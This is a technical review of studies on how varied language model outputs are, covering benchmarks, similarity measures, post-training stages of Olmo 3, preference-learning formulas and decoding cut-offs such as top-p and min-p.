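The benchmark reports the number of distinct answers and a utility score that also accounts for quality. To compute utility, it converts a reward model's score for each answer to a scale from 1 to 10 and counts a repeat of an earlier answer as zero. Later answers weigh less because the imagined user has only an 80% chance of asking for another after each one. A model that wrote the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.24.

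| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
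| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Small models generally gave more distinct answers than large ones, but Llama with 405 billion parameters scored above Llama with 70 billion, and GPT-4o scored above GPT-4o mini (2.65). The Llama models come from three releases, so differences in post-training may explain part of the pattern. Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy stayed flat or fell in larger and newer Llama models.

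Some of the variety in the smallest models' answers is of little use. Llama with 1 billion parameters gave more distinct answers than any of the other nineteen models but had a lower utility than the 405-billion-parameter version. The smallest Gemma, however, had the highest utility in the benchmark.

Eight of the researchers answered each of the 100 prompts that their team wrote. Asked for the best car of 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers that the paper prints. This compares a model with a group of people, and one person asked five times would probably repeat themselves too. But the group is the more relevant comparison for online preference learning, which aims to find out which of many possible answers people prefer.

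Zhang and colleagues then tried to bring Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro up to the level of the eight people. Paraphrasing the prompt before each draw helped only slightly, as did a system prompt that asked for novel answers. Keeping all earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one worked best. All three models then gave roughly as many distinct answers as the human group, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored higher than the group on utility. The human group is small and comes from a single institution, so a wider group would probably give more varied answers. Still, the test shows that these models could write many answers that they seldom gave to the bare prompt.

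### Similarity within and between models

The NoveltyBench scores cover models from 2024 and early 2025. *Artificial Hivemind* measures repetition with a method that later researchers have applied to newer models. Jiang and colleagues collected Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,070 open-ended questions from real ChatGPT conversations. They chose 100 of these questions and sampled 50 answers to each from every model. For 79% of model-question pairs, the average cosine similarity between answers was above 0.8.

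Schaeffer and colleagues found an average of 0.805 for 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, on prompts that asked for metaphors. The prompts differ, so the match is only approximate, but it gives no sign that newer models repeat themselves less.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs of models. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues report that paraphrases of the same question also led to word-for-word overlaps. They give only examples, which can't show how often this happens, but the finding fits the small effect of paraphrasing on NoveltyBench. If different models tend to give the same answers, filling a candidate pool from several of them adds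 less variety than the number of models suggests.

To measure this overlap, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to each question from 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about 8 models on average. If each model had its own kind of answer, all 50 could come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22. The observed average lies between these two extremes, and nobody has measured what it would be for a set of truly varied models.

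### How similar different ideas look

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions. In a later version of their paper, they warn that this range only indicates the scale and is not a matched baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than answers to unrelated questions.

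Schaeffer and colleagues looked for a fairer baseline in answers that 43 of the original models had written. They took pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same question, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Claude Fable 5 decided which ideas differed in one version of the test, and a clustering algorithm used the embeddings to decide in the other.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
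|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same question, different ideas by language-model label | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same question, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same question, all answers, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | – | 61% |

Between a fifth and a third of pairs of answers with different ideas also pass the 0.8 threshold. But the share of pairs that pass is two to three times as high among all answers to the same question, so some repetition remains after correcting for this.

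The size of that remainder is uncertain. The 61% comes from answers by one model at a time, sampled with min-p, a decoding rule meant to add variety. The baseline mixes answers from many models, so it excludes any similarity due to a single model's style. The 61% also appears to be a share of per-question averages, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as a share of pairs. A comparison within single models, with the same kind of average for both figures, would give a more reliable ratio.

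Neither group has a matched set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot on three prompts but didn't use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Metaphors about time

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers of 25 models in two dimensions and saw two main groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

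Schaeffer and colleagues found that reducing the embeddings of the 43 original models' answers to two dimensions kept only 18% to 19% of their variation. They then ran three clustering methods on embeddings with many more dimensions and got 4, 5 and 42 groups for the same answers. This disagreement suggests that counting clusters of embeddings is a poor way to measure how many different ideas the answers contain.

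Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers, 50 from each of their 15 models. According to the labels, a river appears in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers offer several metaphors. Nearly all the rarer metaphors come from these answers, which only 5 of the 15 models write.

| | All 750 answers | 617 answers with one metaphor |
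|---|---|---|
| Share with a river | 80.5% | 85.1% |
| Different comparisons | 37 | 11 |
| Effective number | 6.23 | 1.86 |

The figure of 6.23 comes from counting every comparison in a menu as a separate item, 1,229 in total. The figure of 1.86 is closer to what a candidate pool of single answers would contain. Two answers drawn from this mixture of models would both use a river 72% of the time, and all sixteen answers in a larger pool would do so 8% of the time. But the seven rarest comparisons have an average share of about 0.3%, so each has roughly a 5% chance of appearing in a pool of sixteen. A single model may have fewer alternatives than the mixture, but Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test that.

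The older answers are even more concentrated. A river appears in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The description of two clusters was wrong, since a single metaphor dominates, but the labels support the broader claim that models repeat themselves. It is unclear whether people would give more varied answers to this prompt, because the river has been a standard metaphor for time since antiquity.

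Answers about time also vary unusually little. In samples of 100 answers on each of twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 68% of answers about time and 72% of those about change, but 23% of those about nature. The effective number of ideas ranged from 1.6 for change to 4.9 for nature.

### What rewording the prompt changed

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, *Artificial Hivemind* concluded that the remedy must come from training, because answers stayed similar under the decoding rule min-p. The later version of the paper is milder and treats decoding and training as parts of one solution. Schaeffer and colleagues object to the earlier conclusion because the failure of one decoding rule doesn't show whether changing the prompt would help, and because nobody has shown that min-p increases variety.

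They tested the plain request, "Write a metaphor about" a topic, against five rewordings that they fixed in advance:

- The first asks for a creative metaphor.
- The second asks for an original, memorable metaphor without clichés.
- The third asks for inspiration from an unexpected domain.
- The fourth casts the model as a poet known for startling imagery.
- The fifth tells the model to think of the metaphor that most language models would write, and then to choose a different approach.

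Each of the 15 models wrote 50 answers to each wording of the request on each of the twelve topics, for 54,000 answers in all. Schaeffer and colleagues applied three embedding measures to the answers within each model, between models, and across the whole pool. Each rewording beat the plain request in 80% to 92% of these comparisons. The gains were large within models and in the pool, but weaker between models, where one of the three measures showed no consistent gain.

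The poet prompt gave the largest gains. The effective rank in the table comes from applying the formula for the effective number to the directions in which embeddings vary.

| Measure | Plain request | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank within a model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank, all models pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Average dissimilarity of pooled answers | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Commonest idea, as a share of answers with a labelled idea | 48% | 34% |
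| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

The poet prompt made answers about 26% shorter, so longer answers can't explain the result. The effective rank of the pool nearly tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose by only about a fifth, which was not statistically significant. Much of the gain in the embeddings could therefore be the same ideas in new wording.

The count of ideas has a limitation too, because it leaves out rare ones. Claude Fable 5 labelled 100 answers for each topic and wording, and an idea counted only if at least 10 of them shared it. Under the poet prompt and the prompt to avoid the usual metaphor, the share of answers that fitted none of the counted ideas rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers might contain many new ideas that appear a few times each, or they might be hard to classify for other reasons. This is the most important uncertainty in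 the test for exploration, because a better prompt is supposed to bring up rare ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that rewording the prompt makes the most common idea less dominant, which is enough to rebut the claim that only training can help. They did not measure whether the reworded prompts produced better or worse metaphors.

### The long tail in a million poems

A sample of 50 answers is too small to tell us much about a mode with probability 0.1%. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) uses a far larger sample. Nineteen models wrote 70,680 prompts covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects, and 16 open-weight models answered them with 1,130,888 poems. The study measures words and rhymes, so it doesn't show how many different ideas the poems contain.

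The models have large vocabularies but seldom use their full range. Counting rhymes at most two lines apart, each model rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words, in 9,817 to 20,077 different pairs. But the most frequent 1% of each model's pairs made up between 31% and 50% of its rhymes. The word "light" appears in more than 40% of each model's poems. Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

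In a collection of 1,442 human poems, the top 1% of rhyming pairs covers only 12% of rhymes. That comparison exaggerates the gap because a larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and can cover more of the total. The human poems also come from published poets and have a different mix of forms and subjects.

How much models repeat themselves depends on the request. Matthews and Hamilton took pairs of poems with the same form and subject and divided the number of content words the two poems share by the number that appear in either. The average was highest for haiku (0.159) and lowest for couplets (0.082). It also varied between models, from 0.096 for OLMo 3.1 32B to 0.148 for the two smallest Qwen3 models, which were the most repetitive. On NoveltyBench, by contrast, small models generally gave more distinct answers than larger ones.

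Favourite words differ between model families too. Gemma 3 models use "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, and no other model uses it in more than 2%. A pool drawn from several families would therefore vary more in its words than a pool from one, but the time metaphors suggest that the gain in ideas could be small.

### Rare answers, good answers and their causes

Counting how often each answer appears doesn't distinguish good rare answers from mistakes. Matthews and Hamilton found that the words used by only one model family included ordinary ones such as "remarkably", but also "unrelentless" and "unwavsystem", the second probably from a stray token. NoveltyBench also scores quality, but it uses a reward model, which may give unfamiliar answers scores that are too low.

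For each of 50 questions, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 15 answers and 25 people compare each of 10 pairs of answers. The raters often disagreed about which answer in a pair was better, which suggests that many open questions have several answers of similar quality. But all of the answers came from models, so the ratings don't cover answers too rare to appear in the samples.

Jiang and colleagues found that reward models agreed less with the average human rating when they looked only at answers of similar quality. They take this to mean that reward models handle such answers badly. Part of the drop may be a statistical effect, since correlations usually fall when the range of quality narrows, even if the reward model's errors stay the same size.

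The measurements also don't show why the answers are so concentrated. A model may often use the river metaphor because it is common in the pretraining text, because raters rewarded familiar metaphors, or because developers trained the model on text from other models. The sampling settings also contribute. Jiang and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.9 for their main results, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step, up to about a tenth of the total probability. Nearly all the models in these studies had already gone through post-training, so finding out how much variety the base models had would require comparing the same model before and after each stage of training.

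## Controlled comparisons of training stages

A model that keeps comparing time to a river may have learned the habit in pretraining or afterwards. Researchers can tell which by sampling from the model before and after each training stage. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change variety in instruction following. Later studies disagreed about which stage reduces variety, with some pointing to supervised fine-tuning and others to DPO. It also remained unclear whether post-training removes only bad answers, in which case the narrower candidate pool does little harm to preference learning, or also removes good answers, which raters then never get to choose.

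### Three training routes from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled from 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released checkpoints from every stage. All 13 have seven billion parameters. One is the base model, and the other 12 descend from it by three routes:

- Think goes through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Its fine-tuning data are about 2.3 million answers with written-out reasoning, all from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
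- Instruct goes through the same three stages, but its fine-tuning starts from the fine-tuned Think model. Its 2.2 million examples leave out the reasoning and come from more sources, including three versions of GPT.
- RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Its six versions differ in what they were rewarded for, such as mathematics or code, and in length of training.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from each model at temperature 0.6, on 15 tasks ranging from mathematics and code to summaries, stories and contested questions. They removed the written reasoning and compared only the final answers. They measured diversity as the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between answers to the same prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

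| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's diversity rose during its own fine-tuning, from 38% of the base model's diversity to 62%. The figure of −38 compares the final model with the base model, so it doesn't show this increase. Further training on broader data can therefore bring variety back, although cosine distance doesn't measure whether the same answers returned.

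DPO then removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to how much each model had already narrowed. DPO learns from the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer, and in a narrowed model both are close to the usual answer. The averages cover very different tasks, however. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

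The study can't isolate the effect of having only two teachers, because it didn't train two models that differed only in the number of teachers. Think and Instruct also differ in the content of their data, whether the examples contain reasoning, and their starting points. The recommendation to fine-tune on answers from more models is plausible, but this study didn't test it directly.

RL-Zero kept its variety partly because training changed it so little. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge model preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time, as expected, since none of the rewards concerned stories.

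### Similar content in new wording

The average effective number of modes in a set of 16 answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. This number is a Vendi score, which applies the formula for the effective number of modes to the eigenvalues of the answers' similarity matrix. It equals 1 if all the answers are identical and 16 if they have nothing in common. But it doesn't count distinct groups of answers. If every pair among 16 answers had a cosine distance of 0.12, Think's average, the score would be about 1.9 even though the answers formed no groups.

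The number of effective modes fell most for stories, from 6.9 to 2.6, even as their wording became more varied. In Think's stories, a length-adjusted measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while cosine distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the rise in distinct word sequences may come from base models repeating phrases within a single story, which also lowers the score.

The figures from Karouzos and colleagues show variety of wording holding steady or rising mainly on open-ended tasks, although they describe it as stable or rising overall. On GSM8K the measure fell from 0.45 to 0.32 in Think, and it also fell on two of the three coding tasks. The stories still show that measured variety of wording can rise while the range of content shrinks.

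### Errors removed and correct answers lost

If a base model gives eight correct answers and eight different wrong ones, and training makes all sixteen correct, diversity may fall sharply even if no correct solution has disappeared. To separate this effect from a real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues calculated diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all answers and once over correct answers only. The part of the drop that remains among correct answers is real narrowing, and the rest comes from removing errors.

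They report that 83.4% of the drop persists among correct answers on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow formatting instructions. The share is 57% to 64% on mathematics. On two sets of Python problems, it is 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval.

The values in their appendix give different shares. On IFEval, Instruct's diversity is 0.195 lower than the base model's across all answers and 0.178 lower across correct ones, so 91% of the drop remains when only correct answers are counted. The table repeats this calculation for each task.

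| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Share that persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

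For Think, the same calculation gives 95% on IFEval and 65% on MBPP. In both sets of figures, IFEval is at one end and HumanEval is at the other. The sets differ on MBPP, where most of the drop is due to errors according to the reported share, but to narrowing according to the recalculated one.

Another weakness of the comparison among correct answers is that it includes only prompts that a model answered correctly at least twice. The base model solved only 14% of HumanEval problems within 16 attempts, while Instruct solved 98%. The base model's variety figure therefore comes from a small set of problems, probably the easiest ones. If harder problems allow more varied solutions, the comparison understates how much variety training removed.

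Total diversity can also be high because the errors are varied. One RL-Zero model trained on code solved 67% of HumanEval problems on a single attempt. Its answers were more diverse overall than the base model's (0.439 against 0.411), but its correct answers were less diverse than the Instruct model's (0.071 against 0.091).

For preference learning, what matters most is whether the pool still contains a good answer, and pass@16 measures this directly.

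| Pass@16 | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.8% | 94–97% | 95.2% |
| MATH geometry | 50.3% | 59.7% | 63.3% |
| MBPP | 54.0% | 58.0% | 53.2% |
| IFEval | 74.1% | 91.7% | 89.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 28.5% | 19.3% | 19.6% |

On most tasks, the pool was at least as likely to contain a correct answer after post-training as before. On IFEval, correct answers became more alike, but far more pools contained one. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Its pools contained fewer correct answers after post-training, and a larger share had only wrong ones. These results apply to pools of 16, but Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models overtook models trained with reinforcement learning when the number of samples was large.

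The same test is impossible for stories and contested questions, which have no answer key and are the tasks for which developers most need human preferences. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time, while the diversity of those stories fell by 63%. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested topics, the trained models won more than 90% of comparisons, while diversity fell by 78%. The win rates show that the typical answer improved, but not whether the answers the trained models stopped giving included good ones.

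### What the study tried at inference time

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", but they tested only one inference-time change on post-trained models. They gave Think an empty reasoning block so that it answered without reasoning first. They also compared the base model at temperature 0.6 with the same model at its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1, and found 11% less diversity at 0.6. They did not raise the temperature of a post-trained model, reword the prompt or ask for several alternatives.

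Without reasoning, diversity stayed about the same on most tasks. Karouzos and colleagues write that it did not recover on any task, but in their figures it did recover for summaries.

| Summarisation task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning | Wins against reference summaries, with and without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (Reddit posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38%, then 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98%, then 50% |
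| XSum (news) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96%, then 74% |

Quality fell so much that the extra variety may be mostly poor summaries. The experiment supports the narrower claim that removing the reasoning step does not restore a varied set of good answers. It doesn't test the kind of rewording that Schaeffer and colleagues found made metaphors more varied.

### A preference for familiar text

Two answers with equal reward keep the odds they had under the reference policy, so preference training should leave equally good jokes in their original proportions. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why it may not. If people like familiar text, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets a higher reward. The paper models this as

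r(y) = (usefulness of y) + α log π_ref(y),

where α is the strength of the typicality bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(usefulness/β).

A joke that is ten times as likely as another under the reference policy becomes 100 times as likely if α equals β, and a million times as likely if α is five times β.

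To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. People still tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more likely under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

However, two equally correct answers are not necessarily equally useful. One may be clearer or better organised, and a base model may assign higher probability to clear writing, so some of the estimated bias could be a reasonable preference. The estimates also can't be used directly in the exponent, because they use the log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

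The Olmo results limit how much this bias can explain. Think lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, before it was trained on any preference data. The bias could have reached it indirectly, through teacher models trained on human preferences, but the Olmo study provides no evidence on that. The paper on the bias also proposes asking the model for several answers with probabilities, and reports that this recovered 66.8% of a base model's diversity.

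### From a majority to near certainty

Preference training can also remove an answer that many people like. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider two answers, A and B, where a share p of raters prefers A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits this share if the reward of A exceeds that of B by

d = log(p/(1 − p)).

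The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference odds of A against B by e^(d/β). Substituting d gives

(odds of A against B) = (reference odds) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

In Slocum and colleagues' version of the same result, the probability of A is proportional to π_ref(A) × p^(1/β). They say β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer A, the reference policy gives both answers equally often, and β is 0.1. The odds among raters are 4 to 1, and the policy's odds are 4^10, or about a million to one. It writes A 99.9999% of the time, although one rater in five prefers B. Smaller majorities have a similar effect:

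| Raters who prefer A | A's probability at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

In online learning, this makes an early majority hard to overturn, because later raters will almost never see B.

That is a loss if the 20% disagree because they have different values or tastes, since the policy stops serving them. If they disagree because they misread the question, concentrating on A removes a mistake. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used, and that much of this is probably noise.

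Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, because a single coefficient controls both how varied the policy is and how closely it follows the reference policy. They propose a training objective with a separate weight for each. But in the table, a stronger penalty gives a less extreme policy, and with no penalty the optimal policy would always produce A. The loss of diversity is better described as the result of a penalty too weak to counter the reward.

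Real training may also stop well short of the optimum. In the Olmo study, the reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, yet diversity came nowhere near total collapse, rising by 4 points in Think and falling by 5 in Instruct. The rewards came from programs that check answers, so this is not a direct test of the formula.

### Models that are too varied

Post-trained models are not always less varied than people. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compare model and human answers by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. The model's answers are more repetitive than people's if the ratio is above 1 and more varied if it is below 1.

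For example, if 80% of people answer yes to a question and 20% answer no, two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that says yes 95% of the time agrees with itself with probability 0.905, so the ratio of its agreement to human agreement is 1.33. A model that says yes half the time agrees with itself with probability 0.5, a ratio of 0.74. It is too varied because it gives the common answer too rarely.

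Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models, two from the Gemma family and two from the Qwen family. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while Qwen3.5-2B was close to the human level at 0.99 to 1.10. They also tested the models on CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems, where they measured the similarity of program structure instead of exact matches. The ratios there ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models were too varied, including Qwen3.5-4B, which had been too uniform on the surveys.

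Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. Beyond about 3,000 survey examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of the human level on every survey. With less data, fine-tuning could move a ratio further from 1. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio started at 0.99 and rose to 2.22 early in fine-tuning before it came back down.

The CodeNet result is limited evidence of useful variety because the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Some of Qwen's extra variety may therefore come from wrong programs, as with the RL-Zero model on HumanEval. The study also has no base models, so it can't show how much variety earlier post-training had removed.

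Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that closely matches human answers must therefore match their variety too. The bound is of little use for long answers, because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 300-token program has a divergence of 3 nats, which gives a bound of 1.7, but the gap between two probabilities can never exceed 1.

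The result fits the Olmo study if supervised fine-tuning brings the variety of a model's answers closer to that of its training answers. Answers from thousands of people would then broaden a narrow model, and answers from two similar teachers would narrow a broad one. Preference training has a different target, so more data won't necessarily help in the same way. If 80% of people prefer one answer and β is 0.1, more comparisons would only make the estimate of that 80% more precise, and the optimal policy would still give the majority's answer almost every time.

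## Decoding experiments: temperature, truncation and diverse selection

Raising a post-trained model's temperature is the easiest way to vary a candidate pool, since it needs no training and no new prompt. Karouzos and colleagues did not test it, but other researchers have, along with different ways of cutting off unlikely tokens and of choosing a varied subset from a large pool.

### Three rules for cutting off unlikely tokens

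Most systems discard the least likely tokens before each draw, usually by one of three rules:

- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. The five-token cut-off that Asghari and colleagues used is top-k with k = 5.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top token has 60%, the threshold is 6%.

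Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that each rule makes an assumption about where the sensible tokens end. Top-k assumes that their number is roughly constant, top-p that they hold a constant share of the probability, and min-p that the least likely sensible token always has about the same fraction of the top token's probability. In practice the boundary changes with every token. For example, very few tokens make sense after "The capital of France is", while thousands do after "Once upon a time there was a".

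An invented example shows how these rules interact with temperature. The next token has ten valid options and 10,000 invalid ones. The valid options, numbered k = 0 to 9, have weights e^(−k/T), where T is the temperature, and each invalid token has weight e^(−12/T). The last column gives the effective number of modes, calculated from the valid tokens alone.

| Temperature | Top valid token | Tenth valid token | All invalid tokens | Effective number of valid tokens |
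|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 76% | 0.0002% | 0.03% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 61% | 0.0075% | 4% | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 18% | 0.046% | 62% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.041% | 91% | 5.3 |

At temperature 1, the top token is about 163,000 times as likely as any single invalid token. At temperature 2, it is only 400 times as likely, and the 10,000 invalid tokens have far more total probability than the valid ones. Raising the temperature does make the valid tokens more equal in probability, but the tenth valid token gains little, and its probability falls between temperatures 1.5 and 2.

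A good cut-off would solve this. Top-k with k = 10 removes every invalid token, and a very high temperature then makes the ten valid ones almost equally likely, but choosing k = 10 requires knowing that there are ten valid tokens. Top-p at 0.95 keeps five valid tokens at temperature 1, but at temperature 2 it keeps all ten and about 9,450 invalid ones. Min-p at 0.1 keeps three valid tokens at temperature 1 and only the ten valid ones at temperature 4, but at temperature 6 it also keeps all 10,000 invalid ones.

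### Why random tokens seldom change the idea

Even with a perfect cut-off, sampling varies individual tokens, and most tokens in an answer affect only its wording. In a metaphor about time, the choice between "river" and "thief" determines the comparison, while the words around it mostly affect the phrasing. Raising the temperature flattens the token probabilities at all of these positions equally.

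Suppose one token in a 100-token answer determines which idea it expresses, and the usual idea is 1,000 times as likely as a rare one at that position. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 cuts the ratio to 100. If the same change raises the share of invalid tokens at each position from 0.01% to 1%, the chance that an answer contains no invalid token falls from 99% to 37%. The rare idea is now nearly ten times as likely, but most answers contain an invalid token. Raising the temperature only at the token that determines the idea would avoid this, but an ordinary sampler has no mechanism for identifying that token.

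Flattening the probabilities of whole answers doesn't reliably help either. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) calls this global temperature, while the usual local temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose a policy writes about a river 80% of the time, in 100 equally likely wordings, and about a thief 20% of the time, always in the same words. A global temperature of 2 replaces each answer's probability by its square root and rescales. The river's share then rises to 95%, because flattening favors less likely answers, and each river wording has a probability of only 0.8%, compared with 20% for the thief answer.

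### Valid tokens far down the ranking

Banayeeanzade and colleagues count a token as valid if at least one acceptable answer continues from it. They call a model order-calibrated if every valid token is more likely than every invalid one, as in the invented example.

In the tests on real models, a model was forced to continue a text with a chosen token and then completed the answer by always taking the most likely next token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B graded the result for grammar, meaning and overall quality, and the token counted as valid if all three scores were at least 9 out of 10.

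In one test, the model continued a very short story that began with "In". The most likely next token, "2045", led to a story that scored 10. So did the tokens at rank 507 (which made the first word "Inebriated"), rank 10,002 ("Eco-Station") and rank 35,007 ("Darth"). But the token at rank 208 produced "Ineeded", and the one at rank 508 put a word in another script into an English sentence. Any rank cut-off that keeps "Inebriated" would also keep "Ineeded", because the token that produced "Ineeded" is more likely.

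The stories also show that an unusual token doesn't always lead to an unusual idea. In the "Eco-Station" story, the last human waters a glowing fern, and in the "Darth" story, a droid in Darth Vader's castle waters a glowing flower.

For any cut-off, Banayeeanzade and colleagues calculated precision (the share of kept tokens that are valid) and recall (the share of valid continuations that the model can still reach). They tested three consecutive tokens in answers to NoveltyBench prompts, trying every tenth token down to rank 1,000 at each step, which makes a million branches. Even the best possible cut-offs lost some precision or recall, and the trade-off worsened from the first token to the third.

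In a study of 14 models, larger models in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families had slightly better trade-offs between precision and recall. At a precision of 0.8, however, recall stayed low and did not rise steadily with size.

The measured trade-offs probably exaggerate how mixed valid and invalid tokens are in the model's ranking. The grader agreed with human labels on 81% of 100 answers, and random grading errors would make the tokens look mixed even if the model ranked them perfectly. The story examples show that some of the mixing is real.

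### How the losses multiply

The first theorem in *Sampling More, Getting Less* concerns what happens over a whole answer. Precision multiplies from one token to the next, and so does recall, so the logarithms of the losses add up. Call a step hard if any cut-off with a precision loss of at most η has a recall loss of at least ρ, where both losses are negative logarithms. If an answer has m hard steps and at least a share 1 − δ of the answers must be valid, then recall is at most

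exp(−ρ × (m − log(1/(1 − δ))/η))

whenever the bracket is positive.

The proof limits the total loss of precision, summed over steps on a log scale, to log(1/(1 − δ)). Each hard step either adds more than η to this total or loses recall, so only a few hard steps can avoid losing recall. Suppose that 80% of answers must be valid, η is 0.05, and a hard step with high precision loses at least 10% of valid continuations. The limit is then 0.223, so at most four steps can add more than 0.05 each. With 20 hard steps, at most 19% of valid answers remain reachable, and with 100, at most 0.004% do.

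This loss of recall may overstate the damage to exploration, because recall is measured over strings rather than ideas. If an idea has a billion valid wordings, a cut-off can remove nearly all of them and the model can still produce the idea. Recall of ideas would fall as fast only if the hard steps were the ones that determined the idea, and the experiment didn't test that.

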